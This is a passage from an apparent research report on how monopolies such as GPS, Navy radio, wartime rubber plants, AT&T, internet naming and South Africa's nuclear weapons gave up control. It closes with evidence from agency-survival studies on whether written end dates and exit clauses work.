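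The planners also had a precedent in Transit, an older satellite system that the Navy had opened to civilians in 1967. By 1983, only about 800 of its nearly 39,000 users were military.

Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, reports that nobody has found a presidential directive behind Reagan's statement. Former officials could not recall the statement changing anything in the programme. But it made an obscure military project famous, and officials who favoured civil users cited it for years in arguments within the government.

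Later promises were more specific. In 1991 the United States told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, that the public GPS service would be free for at least ten years from 1993. A year later it extended the offer for the foreseeable future and promised at least six years' notice before ending the service. Pace and colleagues doubted that such statements would be enough to reassure foreign governments, and recommended formal agreements.

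### Blurring the public signal

The designers had expected the public code to be accurate to about 100 metres at best. In tests during the 1970s, cheap receivers using it were accurate to within 20 to 30 metres. According to Pace and colleagues, this led the Defense Department to seek a national policy on who should get such accuracy, which resulted in Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the public signal.

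The satellites broadcast slightly wrong times and orbital data. A clock error of a third of a microsecond shifts the measured distance by 100 metres, so very small errors were enough. They drifted slowly, so a user could not quickly average them away. Military receivers could decode and remove the errors.

The Defense Department began adding a deliberate error to civilian GPS signals in March 1990 and set it to zero six months later, according to the official *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. Troops preparing for the Gulf War had too few military receivers, so the Pentagon bought about 13,000 civilian ones from two companies. Nearly 90 per cent of the GPS receivers used in the war were commercial models. The department restored the error in July 1991 but turned it off again for the intervention in Haiti in 1994. The error was meant to protect American forces, but it had hindered them both times.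 McLaughlin adds that neither opponent seemed able to use GPS against those forces, so switching it off carried little risk.

Civilians also found a way to reduce the errors, called differential correction. A station at a precisely known location compares its true position with the one its GPS receiver reports. The difference is the error at that moment, which is almost the same for nearby receivers, so the station broadcasts a correction for them to apply. Surveyors adopted the method in the late 1980s, and one company later claimed accuracy of about 40 centimetres for paying subscribers.

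The Department of Transportation also began paying to correct the errors that the Department of Defense was deliberately adding to the civilian GPS signal. In January 1996 the Coast Guard, then part of the Department of Transportation, declared its correction network for harbours operational. The department's Federal Aviation Administration was planning to send corrections to aircraft by satellite.

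The military's best argument for keeping the errors in the civilian signal during peacetime was that civilians would come to depend on the better signal, and no president could then easily take it away. That prediction was probably right, but civilians were already getting the same accuracy by other means. By 1995 they had more than ten times as many receivers as the military.

### A promise with a date

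In March 1996, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* announced Clinton's "intention to discontinue" Selective Availability within a decade, which would give the military time to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide each year whether to continue it, on the advice of the Secretary of Defense and other officials. The public service would remain free and worldwide.

This was weaker than a sunset clause, because the errors would not stop automatically in 2006 and a president could have kept them in place. The same directive required the Defense Department to keep operating GPS and to develop ways of denying it to enemies. Still, manufacturers welcomed the policy. FlightGlobal reported at the time that their trade council said foreign customers could now invest with confidence.

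Open access to GPS was partly a way to discourage competitors. American officials hoped to make GPS the world's standard. Weeden explains that this might remove other countries' incentive to build their own systems, leaving everyone reliant on one that the American military controlled. Pace and colleagues had made a similar point in 1995, noting that it is difficult to compete with a free service. They thought a true rival unlikely as long as the United States ran GPS reliably and did not charge for it.

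The United States kept its promise almost six years early, ending Selective Availability just after midnight, Washington time, on the night of 1 May 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that civilians would be able to fix their positions up to ten times more accurately. In *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, the government predicted that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that one receiver had a horizontal error of 2.8 metres in the first few hours. That figure is not directly comparable with the official ones, because the 100-metre limit was meant to hold 95 per cent of the time.

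Several pressures help explain the early date. Differential correction had removed much of the military value of the errors, which still made positions less accurate for legitimate users. The military was also developing "navigation warfare", which includes jamming the public signals in a conflict zone but not elsewhere. In 1999 the European Union had launched its own satellite navigation programme, Galileo. Weeden seems to connect the early date with foreign competition, though he doesn't cite a document in which an official gives that reason.

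The 2006 target cannot have forced a decision in 2000. The annual review may have helped, because it required the president to take up the question that year. But the review would probably have ended differently if the errors had still been useful and the military had lacked a substitute for them.

Until 2007, civilians depended on each new president to leave the deliberate errors off. On 18 September that year, the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*. This commitment was more credible than a statement of intent because a later president could not simply turn the feature back on in satellites built without it. The government kept other means of control, however, since it still supplies the orbit and clock data that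 the satellites broadcast and can still switch a signal off.

### What the military kept

Under current policy, the United States keeps nearly everything except the ability to exclude civilians in normal times. That policy is set out in the White House's *Memorandum on Space Policy Directive 7* (2021), which President Donald Trump signed in his first term. *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update* (Martin, 2026), an April 2026 briefing by the head of the government's coordinating office for satellite navigation, still listed the directive as in force.

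- Ownership and operation. The Secretary of Defense is responsible for developing, buying, operating and securing GPS. The Space Force runs the satellites and ground stations, and it kept them in July 2026 when the Air Force took over the programmes for military receivers, according to Jamison (2026), in *AFLCMC Takes Full Ownership of Military GPS Programs From Space Force*.
- Encrypted signals. The military decides which allies may use them. A newer military signal, called M-code, is separate from the public ones, so American forces can jam the public signals in an area and continue to navigate.
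- Local denial. The directive calls for better ways to deny GPS to enemies "without unduly disrupting" civilian access outside an area of military or homeland security operations. It makes no such promise to civilians inside that area.
- The right to change the policy. The directive creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court.

In December 2025 a presidential order moved away from free access to data for tracking objects in orbit, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Refocuses on Space in New Executive Order*. GPS users have no contract that would prevent a similar change, although charging them or cutting them off would be far more politically damaging. Some government officials have repeatedly suggested charging GPS users to recover part of the cost, but the idea never gained much support because it would have encouraged rivals.

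Civilian agencies gained some influence. The 1996 directive created a board that the Defense and Transportation Departments chaired jointly, and President George W. Bush replaced it in 2004 with a more senior committee. But the sharing of control was limited and stayed within the U.S. government. The Defense Department kept control of the GPS budget under the 1996 arrangement, and according to Weeden, civil agencies complained that it moved slowly on decisions it disliked. The present committee, on which foreign governments have no seats, can recommend policy, but the Secretary of Defense has primary responsibility for funding the system.

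The United States did open one part of the GPS business to competition. It published the specifications of the public signals, so anyone could design and sell receivers. The military also benefited, because the large civilian market lowered prices and drove innovation. In 1975 analysts expected a military receiver to cost about $25,000, but by 1993 the Defense Department was paying under $1,600.

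But a company that makes GPS receivers has no control over the satellites they depend on. In the terms used for the other cases, the United States gave the public open access to GPS but did not transfer control of it. Nor is the government preparing to do so. SatNews' *Space Force Awards Lockheed Martin $514M to Build Resilient GPS IIIF Satellites* (2026) reported a new satellite order in June 2026. The Space Force expects to award the next contract for maintaining and upgrading the ground controls in mid-2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026).

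The military's power to deny GPS locally may be less convenient to use than the policy implies. Congress's auditors found that full deployment of secure military receivers had slipped to 2049 or later, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026). As the Gulf War showed, an army that relies on civilian receivers has to be careful about interfering with the civilian signal.

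### Why free access was not enough for Europe

European governments had been interested in satellite navigation since the 1980s. They explored an international system and a share in GPS itself, but according to Weeden, the United States blocked both. The European Union then started Galileo in 1999, partly for sovereignty and partly to strengthen its space industry. American attempts to talk the EU out of the project only strengthened its support.

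Europe had no say over GPS and no assurance that the United States would keep it running for Europeans in a crisis in which their interests differed. Galileo continued even after the United States ended Selective Availability in 2000, which made the public GPS signal far more accurate. Several of the countries behind the project, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, also had access to the encrypted military service.

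This evidence is less clear than it looks, because Europe might have wanted its own satellites for jobs and technology even if it had trusted the United States completely. But a dispute over frequencies suggests that dependence was also a serious concern. The Europeans planned to place Galileo's encrypted government signal on top of M-code, so that the United States could not jam it without also jamming its own signal. They meant to advertise Galileo as "jam-proof". It is uncertain whether the plan would have worked, but its purpose was to escape the power the United States had kept to deny others access.

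In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote to several European defence ministers asking them to help change the plan. Some agreed with him, but they did not control Galileo. Under a 2004 settlement, Europe moved its signal so that it no longer directly overlapped M-code, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible and usable together and to keep an open service free. The United States could therefore still jam Galileo locally, but it had to accept that Galileo would exist.

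Under Bush's December 2004 policy, the United States still wanted the world's leading military service, but it now aimed only for its civilian signals to compete with foreign ones and remain an essential part of international navigation. Weeden reads this as an admission that the United States could not control satellite navigation worldwide. RAND's forecast was wrong even though the United States had kept GPS free and improved it.

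The Russian and Chinese systems are weaker evidence about promises of access. The Soviet Union was building GLONASS, its near-copy of GPS, while the United States was still launching GPS satellites. As a Cold War enemy, it would have wanted a separate system whatever the Americans promised to civilians. GLONASS did affect American policy, because the Soviet Union did not try to keep civilians out. McLaughlin notes that restricting GPS could therefore have driven users, and the manufacturers who served them, to the Soviet system. China later built its own global system, BeiDou, presumably also for military reasons, since its armed forces could hardly plan to rely on signals that the American military might jam in a war between them.

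The GPS monopoly ended in much the same way as the American monopoly on the bomb, because other governments built the technology themselves. The United States never gave them any of its satellites or a vote on how GPS was run. It did not use force or law to stop rival systems, but it discouraged Galileo, which its European allies were planning. Those allies had to pay for a complete system to get the control that free access to GPS had not given them.

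Ordinary users benefited because many smartphones now combine signals from GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, which gives them faster and more accurate positions and some protection if one system fails. The protection is weaker against deliberate attack, because the civilian signals use similar frequencies and a jammer can block them together. In 2024, false signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

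The United States now also has to worry about competition from foreign navigation systems. In July 2024, the government's outside advisers on satellite navigation warned that Galileo and BeiDou were offering more advanced services than GPS and better protection against jamming and false signals. The 2021 directive requires officials to report every four years on whether civilian GPS can still compete with foreign services.

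## Which other technology monopolies gave up control, and what did they have in common?

In the atomic programme, Intelsat and GPS, the holders gave up control slowly and kept what they needed most. In five other cases that look more generous, either someone with power over the holder insisted, or the holder no longer had much use for what it gave up. The US Navy returned private radio stations after the First World War, and the American government sold its synthetic rubber plants. AT&T gave up its patents and later its local telephone networks. The United States ended its oversight of the internet's naming system, and South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons.

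### How the examples were chosen

Monopolies that ended are better documented than those that lasted, because the ending left a law, a court case or a date for historians to write about. Anyone who searches for monopolies that gave up control will find plenty, and may conclude that most of them do. But these examples can't show how common it is, because the search leaves out the monopolies that kept control.

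A fair sample would choose monopolies by how they began. A researcher could list every technology over which the American government took exclusive control in the two world wars, and follow each one to the present. The list would include radio, which the Navy controlled for three years; synthetic rubber, which the government controlled for about fourteen; and nuclear weapons, on which the government has had a legal monopoly for eighty years.

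The sample would also need ordinary and unusual cases. The Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so closely that the recipe was eventually lost. The Dutch company ASML has for years been the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and no law or treaty requires it to share them.

Two narrow counts suggest that monopolies may rarely give up control. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), AT&T was the only American monopoly in a hundred years to be broken up under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main law against monopolization. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only South Africa has given up all of its weapons. Neither count is a proper base rate, because many dominant companies lose their position without a court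 order, and most nuclear states never had a monopoly on anything beyond their own borders.

### The Navy returns the radio stations

The Navy wanted to control American radio before the country entered the First World War. The only important American radio company was a subsidiary of the British firm Marconi, and stations interfered with one another's signals. In December 1916, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels recommended that Congress buy every commercial station within two years and license no new ones. Marconi and many leading radio engineers objected, and the bill was still in committee when the United States entered the war. Howeth's *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (1963), a chapter of a history by a retired Navy captain, describes the episode.

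In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter written a week before the United States declared war, Daniels asked for emergency powers and also wanted to buy stations that private companies did not need and run them "in peace and war". The Navy took control of all radio stations on 7 April 1917. It then bought the coastal stations of Marconi and Federal Telegraph without waiting for Congress's approval. The New York Herald (1918) reported that by December 1918 the Navy owned all but sixteen of the commercial shore stations.

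Hearings on the bill resumed a month after the armistice. A Pennsylvania congressman complained that the Navy had spent public money on equipment after the committee had refused permission. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses of Congress, and on 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill. In July President Woodrow Wilson approved returning the stations to their owners on 1 March 1920, a little less than three years after the Navy had taken them.

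The Navy returned the stations it had borrowed but kept those it had bought, which left it owning most of the stations on the coast. Congress therefore let it carry private messages for two years wherever commercial service was inadequate. Congress extended that permission in 1922 and 1925 and made it permanent in 1927.

By then, most naval officers had given up on a government monopoly and were backing a private one. Marconi wanted exclusive use of General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance transmitter of the day. In April 1919 two officers persuaded General Electric to break off talks with Marconi, arguing that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. General Electric instead bought out the British shareholders of Marconi's American subsidiary, and in October it formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

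RCA limited foreigners to a fifth of its voting stock and invited a naval officer to its board meetings. According to Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963), the alternator gave it "a virtual U.S. monopoly" in long-distance radio. General Electric had wanted a government charter to guarantee that monopoly, but Daniels hesitated to sign one, so no law kept competitors out. Still, by March 1920 one dominant operator had replaced another in transatlantic radio.

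### The rubber plants go to the companies that ran them

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. The government paid for a synthetic rubber industry and hired tyre, oil and chemical companies to run the plants. Private firms could legally build their own plants, but few wanted to compete with a government that sold at cost. President Harry Truman made this point about butyl, the rubber used for inner tubes, in a message to Congress published by the Truman Library (1952).

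Officials drew up the first plan to sell the plants in 1946, but too few buyers came forward for the main ones. Truman sent Congress another plan in January 1950, and five months later North Korea invaded the South. By January 1952 the plants were producing at a rate of 850,000 tons a year, up from 270,000 two years earlier, and Truman asked Congress to put off selling most of them. Congress extended the law behind the programme in 1950 and again in 1952.

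The law that ended government ownership of the rubber factories was enacted on 7 August 1953, eleven days after the Korean armistice. Its text appears in the United States Code as *Disposal of Government-Owned Rubber-Producing Facilities* (2014). A three-member commission had to invite bids for at least six months and negotiate for at least seven more. Its contracts would take effect unless Congress disapproved them within a review period. The government had to shut down any factory left unsold and could not make rubber there again without a new Act of Congress.

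These terms favoured release, because opponents had to win a vote to stop the sale and the government could not keep a plant running by rejecting the bids for it. However, Congress required the whole sale to cover at least 500,000 tons a year of general-purpose rubber and 43,000 tons of butyl, or none of it would go ahead. In January 1955 the commission reported sales well above both figures, and the sales went through that year.

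The economist Robert Solo examined the results for a Senate subcommittee and found in *Synthetic Rubber* (1959) that the plants went mostly to the companies that had been operating them.

- Butyl: only Standard Oil of New Jersey and its affiliates bid. Standard claimed 163 patents on the product.
- General-purpose rubber: each plant drew one bid, from its operator, except in Los Angeles, where a Shell subsidiary outbid the operator.
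- Butadiene, the main ingredient of general-purpose rubber: fifteen bidders competed for eight plants, and companies connected with the previous operation won seven.

Solo thought patents had deterred outsiders. The government had let the operators build their own patented processes into public plants, so a newcomer would have had to pay the previous operator an unknown fee. He also said he could not rule out an agreement among the companies not to bid against one another. An earlier plan, which Truman endorsed in 1950, would have capped how much capacity one firm could buy, but the Eisenhower administration dropped these safeguards.

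For ten years, the government kept the right to recall the plants. Buyers had to be able to restart equivalent production within 180 days of a request, with an extension if they could not get labour or materials. Solo considered this requirement weak because labour and materials would be scarce in the kind of crisis that would prompt a request.

Canada faced the same emergency with the same technology but kept its one large plant, built at Sarnia, Ontario, in public ownership. When no private buyer appeared after the war, it put the plant into a state company, Polymer Corporation. By 1951 Polymer had replaced the private contractors with its own staff. It paid dividends to the Treasury and was still publicly owned when Solo wrote, so few histories of released monopolies would mention it.

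One of the AEC's successors later commissioned Samuelson's *The U.S. government synthetic rubber program, 1941-1955* (1976) to find lessons for bringing new energy technologies to market. Solo had already drawn the lesson that when a government hires private companies to run its monopoly, it has largely chosen the future owners.

### AT&T loses its patents, then its network

AT&T ran the Bell System, which by 1974 handled over 85 per cent of local telephone service in the United States and a similar share of long-distance service. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, sold 82 per cent of telephone equipment. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to break the company up, but in 1956 it settled for much less. The settlement required AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

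The settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of those in force in the country, including many from Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor. In *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured other companies' use of these patents by counting citations in later patents. Over five years these citations rose by 17 per cent, and young or small companies and lone inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

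Almost none of the increase was in telephones. Rivals could copy a Bell telephone for free, but AT&T's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. The settlement therefore made it easier for companies to enter other industries, where AT&T had patents but no business to protect, and did very little in the telephone industry, which the lawsuit was about.

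The Justice Department sued again in 1974, after long-distance and equipment companies complained that AT&T was shutting them out of its local networks. William Baxter, who was in charge of the case when it came to trial in 1981, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration to settle. AT&T's directors authorized negotiations by the end of that year. On 1 January 1984 the company gave up its local networks to seven new regional companies, which had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms and could not make equipment.

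The break-up of AT&T took decades, as its legal form shows. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) amended the 1956 settlement of a 1949 lawsuit. That lawsuit had accused AT&T of monopolizing telephone equipment, but in 1984 the company lost its local networks.

Competitors benefited quickly. Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that the break-up raised American telecommunications patenting by 19 per cent, based on a comparison of technologies in which AT&T had been active with similar ones in which it had not. AT&T's patenting fell by about a quarter, but the number of important inventions it made did not fall.

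AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The local monopolies survived under new ownership. A household that wanted a telephone line in 1984 could still get one from only one company, although it now had more choice of equipment and long-distance carrier.

### The internet's master list

Computers look up internet names ending in .com or .uk by consulting a master list that shows where to find each ending's records. Someone has to maintain that list, hand out blocks of numerical addresses and keep a register of technical codes. Engineers call these jobs the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. Researchers did this work under American government contracts until the late 1990s.

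In 1998 the Commerce Department promised to hand the naming system to the private sector. A new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the daily work under a contract with the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA. The government could still approve or refuse changes to the master list and could give the contract to another organization. The department's 1998 policy paper set a deadline of 30 September 2000 for finishing the transition. There was no penalty for missing it, and the government kept renewing its role for another sixteen years.

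Engineers and other countries pressed the American government to finish the handover. On the day the contract ended, the internet engineer Brian Carpenter recalled an old worry that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, would claim the work as its right. He and his colleagues had not wanted the work to stay with the American government either (Carpenter, 2016, *contract has expired, transition arrangements are now in effect*). Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013 made the government's role harder to defend abroad. Nine months later the NTIA announced that it would give up the role if the transition plan met its criteria, but it would not accept a plan that put other governments in charge.

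According to the Congressional Research Service's *Should the U.S. Relinquish Its Authority Over the Internet Domain Name System?*, ICANN's board then submitted a plan in March 2016. The NTIA found in June that the plan met the criteria, and in August ICANN reported that it had finished the remaining tasks. After that, the NTIA only had to let the contract expire.

That made the opponents' job harder. The advocacy group TechFreedom said the NTIA was breaking a federal law on the use of taxpayers' money, according to CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016). Other opponents asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, to intervene. On 1 October, Strickling (2016) announced in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* that the court had refused, and the contract expired that day.

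The naming system remained a monopoly, because the internet needs a single master list for a name to lead to the same place everywhere. Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016) notes that an affiliate of ICANN now does the work. Control passed from the US government, which had supervised ICANN as a contractor, to ICANN and the community of companies, engineers, governments and users that it answers to. The United States kept the .gov and .mil endings, and ICANN remained a Californian corporation subject to American courts. The government mainly gave up a power to refuse, which it had used sparingly.

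### South Africa takes apart its bombs

The South African state had exclusive control of nuclear weapons technology within its own country. It never had a world monopoly, since other states had far more nuclear weapons, but it is the only state to have built them and then destroyed them all.

South Africa finished its first full-scale nuclear device in 1977, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. The device had no core of highly enriched uranium because the enrichment plant had not yet made enough. By the end of the 1980s, the country had six complete bombs and part of a seventh. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* dates President F. W. de Klerk's order to destroy them to 26 February 1990. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *South Africa’s path from a nuclear-weapon state to a non-nuclear-weapon state* dates it to the end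 of 1989, which may be when he made the decision rather than when he gave the formal order.

By then the threats that had justified the bombs were fading. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk was trying to bring South Africa out of its isolation. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's account, keeping the weapons "simply made no sense". Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want to leave bombs to the black majority government likely to follow it.

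No treaty required South Africa to disarm when de Klerk gave the order. The country dismantled its bombs in secret, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and did not tell the world about the bombs until March 1993. Inspectors therefore had to verify that a programme they had never seen had ended. In September 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what its pilot enrichment plant could have made. Some researchers still doubt that the country disclosed everything, according to South African History Online.

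South Africa kept the uranium, under international inspection. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade material, plus 55 kilograms enriched to 80 per cent. NTI estimates that each bomb had used 50 to 60 kilograms. By these estimates, South Africa still had enough weapons-grade uranium for five or six more bombs after destroying six.

### The cases side by side

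The table counts years from the start of each monopoly, or from the best available substitute where the start is unclear.

| Case | Kind of release | Years | Who pushed | Written term | What the holder kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy radio, 1920 | Open entry | 3 | Congress, radio companies | Wartime power only | Coastal stations it had bought |
| US reactors, 1954 | Open entry | 8 | Industry, Congress, the White House | None | The fuel and its enrichment |
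| Intelsat votes, 1973 | Shared control | 8 | Other member countries | Duty to renegotiate by a set date | Up to 40 per cent of votes |
| South African bombs, about 1990 | Dissolution | 13 | The president | None | The uranium |
| US rubber plants, 1955 | Sale | 14 | Congress, industry | Timetable in the 1953 law | Ten-year right of recall |
| Internet naming, 2016 | Change of holder | 18, from the promise | Engineers, other countries | Target of 2000, missed; later a contract expiry | Legal jurisdiction, .gov and .mil |
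| GPS accuracy, 2000 | Open access | 27, from the start of development | Civilian users, the prospect of rivals | Intention to act by 2006 | The satellites, military signals and jamming |
| AT&T patents, 1956 | Open entry outside telephones | At least 7, from the first lawsuit | Justice Department | None | The whole telephone business |
| AT&T networks, 1984 | Break-up; local monopolies changed holder | At least 35, from the first lawsuit | Justice Department, competitors | None | Long distance, equipment, laboratories |
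| Intelsat's satellites, 2001 | Sale | 37 | Competitors, Congress | Deadline in a 2000 law | Public-service duties, through a treaty body |
| US uranium enrichment, 1998 | Sale | 51 | Foreign competitors, Congress | None at the start | The plants, leased to the buyer |
| US nuclear weapons | None | 80 so far | Nobody with the power to insist | None | Everything |

The Navy gave up control the fastest, probably because it had borrowed some of its stations from owners who still wanted them and could ask Congress for them. It returned those stations but kept the ones it had bought, to which nobody had a comparable claim. Nobody had such a claim to the atomic plants or the GPS satellites either, because the government had built them for itself.

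Several of these releases put control in private hands without spreading it very far, because it went to those already closest to the technology. The companies that had run the rubber plants bought them. RCA took over the staff of Marconi's American subsidiary, and Howeth writes that the only immediate difference for them was the company name on the pay cheque. ICANN took control of the naming system it had administered for eighteen years.

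### What recurs, and where it fails

In many of the cases, the monopoly holder faced rivals. Foreign enrichment plants, American satellite companies and Europe's plans for Galileo all made exclusive control less useful to the holder or harder to defend. But a foreign rival can also be a reason to concentrate control, as it was when the Navy backed RCA to keep the British out. Internet naming fits this pattern least well. No competing master list had many users in 2016, and the International Telecommunication Union, the other claimant that engineers feared, would have taken over the monopoly without ending it.

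Holders also tend to give up exclusive control when it becomes less valuable to them. Civilians had found ways around the deliberate errors in GPS, and South Africa's generals no longer expected the war that the bombs were meant to deter. AT&T in 1984 is the clearest exception. It still dominated every part of the telephone business, and its control of the local networks protected its other monopolies. It gave up the local networks because it faced a trial that it might lose.

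An outside authority that can compel the holder seems to matter most when the holder wants to keep control. Congress overruled Daniels, though it did not overrule the AEC or the Air Force, and a court supervised the break-up of AT&T. GPS doesn't fit this pattern well, because nobody could order a president to improve the public signal. Nor do South Africa and the internet contract, because in both cases the national government chose when to give up control. None of the cases clearly shows a national government, as a whole, giving up a technology that it still badly wanted for itself.

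Commercial demand helped to open up reactors, rubber and satellites, because companies that expected to profit from a technology lobbied for access and could pay for it. Demand also affected when control passed and who received it, as the rubber auction showed. South Africa's bombs fit this pattern least well, because they had no lawful buyers. Their uranium had civilian uses, and South Africa kept it.

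Opponents of a monopoly have their best argument when the emergency that justified it ends. The Navy lost its stations within sixteen months of the armistice, though the government kept its rubber plants for ten years, through a second war. But Congress wrote a stricter atomic monopoly into law a year after Japan surrendered. Officials in the atomic programme could point to a new danger, that another country would build the bomb.

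### What a dozen chosen cases cannot show

The table doesn't show how likely a monopoly is to give up control. Eleven of its twelve rows describe monopolies that did, because people remember those cases. Adding a dozen monopolies that never ended would lower that proportion, even though the historical facts would be the same.

These cases are also weak evidence about what causes monopolies to give up control. To know whether rivals do, a researcher would have to check how often monopolies with rivals keep control. The American government, for example, has had nuclear rivals abroad since 1949 but has kept its legal monopoly on nuclear weapons at home. Several conditions also usually occurred together. By the time the government sold its rubber plants, the Korean War was over, industry wanted the plants, and a new administration disliked government ownership, so nobody can say which of these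 would have been enough alone.

The cases are not independent, because the United States was the holder, or the most powerful member, in every row except those for AT&T, where it was the plaintiff, and South Africa. *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (1977) describes an American tendency to "reduce or eliminate governmental ownership as soon as possible", citing the telegraph and communications satellites. A table drawn from countries more comfortable with state companies might have more rows like Polymer's.

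How long a monopoly took to give up control depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently. GPS took 27 years to offer civilians its full public accuracy, counting from the start of development, but only ten counting from when the military first added errors to the signal. Intelsat took eight years or 37, depending on whether giving up a share of the votes counts as giving up control.

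## Do written end dates and exit clauses work?

Written end dates close some institutions, but another body usually takes over the work, and legislatures tend to renew the powers that governments value most. End dates are better at making legislators vote on a power again, which sometimes leads to new limits. Exit conditions have less of a track record. The one condition tied to AGI, in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, was removed in April 2026 before anyone had used it.

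Intelsat's renegotiation clause led to new terms, three years late, but one case cannot show how often such clauses work. The closest thing to a larger test is political scientists' counts of how many public bodies survive.

### How long public bodies last

Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 agencies that existed inside the US government's executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 were still there in 1973. The other 27, or 15 per cent, were gone, which seemed to confirm the common belief that agencies almost never close.

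Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, challenged that belief by tracking agencies from their creation instead. He included agencies that the government's official manual listed as created between 1946 and 1997, except advisory, multilateral and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59 per cent) had ended by the close of 1997, although the article gives the share as 62 per cent.

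Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman drew his sample, which tended to miss short-lived agencies. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940, for example, was on neither of his lists, so he could not count its death. Kaufman also looked only inside executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones. The definition of death also matters. Lewis did not count an agency as dead if it merely changed its name or moved whole into a larger one, but he did if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff and some of its work carried on.

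Lewis then used a Cox model to estimate how much different features multiply an agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency that has survived so far will end in the next year. Agencies designed to be temporary had about 3.7 times the hazard rate of permanent ones (e^1.30, from a coefficient of 1.30). Agencies created by statute had roughly half the hazard rate of those created by executive action. A temporary agency created by statute would therefore have about 1.8 times the hazard rate of a permanent one created by executive action.

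This is the best statistical evidence that planning for an end makes an end more likely, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a written date. Legislators presumably make an agency temporary when they expect its job to end. The Resolution Trust Corporation, one of Lewis's examples, existed to sell the assets of failed savings banks, and it closed in 1995 after selling most of them. It might have closed at about the same time without a deadline.

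An agency's hazard rate of termination was also about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. A later paper, *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), found that the risk peaked about five years after an agency began. If that pattern is general, an end date set twenty years ahead would arrive long after the risk had peaked.

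International organizations also end more often than their reputation suggests. Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 organizations with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of these (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years. This count includes organizations that merged, were replaced by a successor or showed no sign of activity for ten years. The endings clustered around the two world wars and the end of the Cold War. Organizations with worldwide membership lasted longer than regional ones, and security organizations were the most likely to shut down without a replacement.

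The three percentages aren't directly comparable because they cover different lengths of time. The data cover only a year or two for some of Lewis's agencies, but nearly two centuries for a few of the international organizations. Large bodies also die less often than the averages imply. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only twenty-one deaths of major organizations since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones.

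Only four of the 218 defunct international organizations ended because their founding treaty expired. Governments seldom write expiry dates into such treaties, so the low count doesn't show that expiry dates fail. Testing whether they work would require knowing how many treaties had an end date and how many of those treaties the members extended.

### Powers that outlive the agency

Of the international organizations that ended, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with or disappeared into another body, so some of the work of nearly half of them probably continued elsewhere. The work of American agencies has also continued after they closed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* notes that the Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, passed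 into an Economic Policy Board a year later. Lewis accepts that once Congress has authorized an activity, the government "rarely relinquishes that authority". The death rate for agencies' powers must therefore be a good deal lower than the 59 per cent he found for the organizations themselves.

The Atomic Energy Commission would count as a death under almost any definition, yet the government kept making nuclear weapons without a pause.

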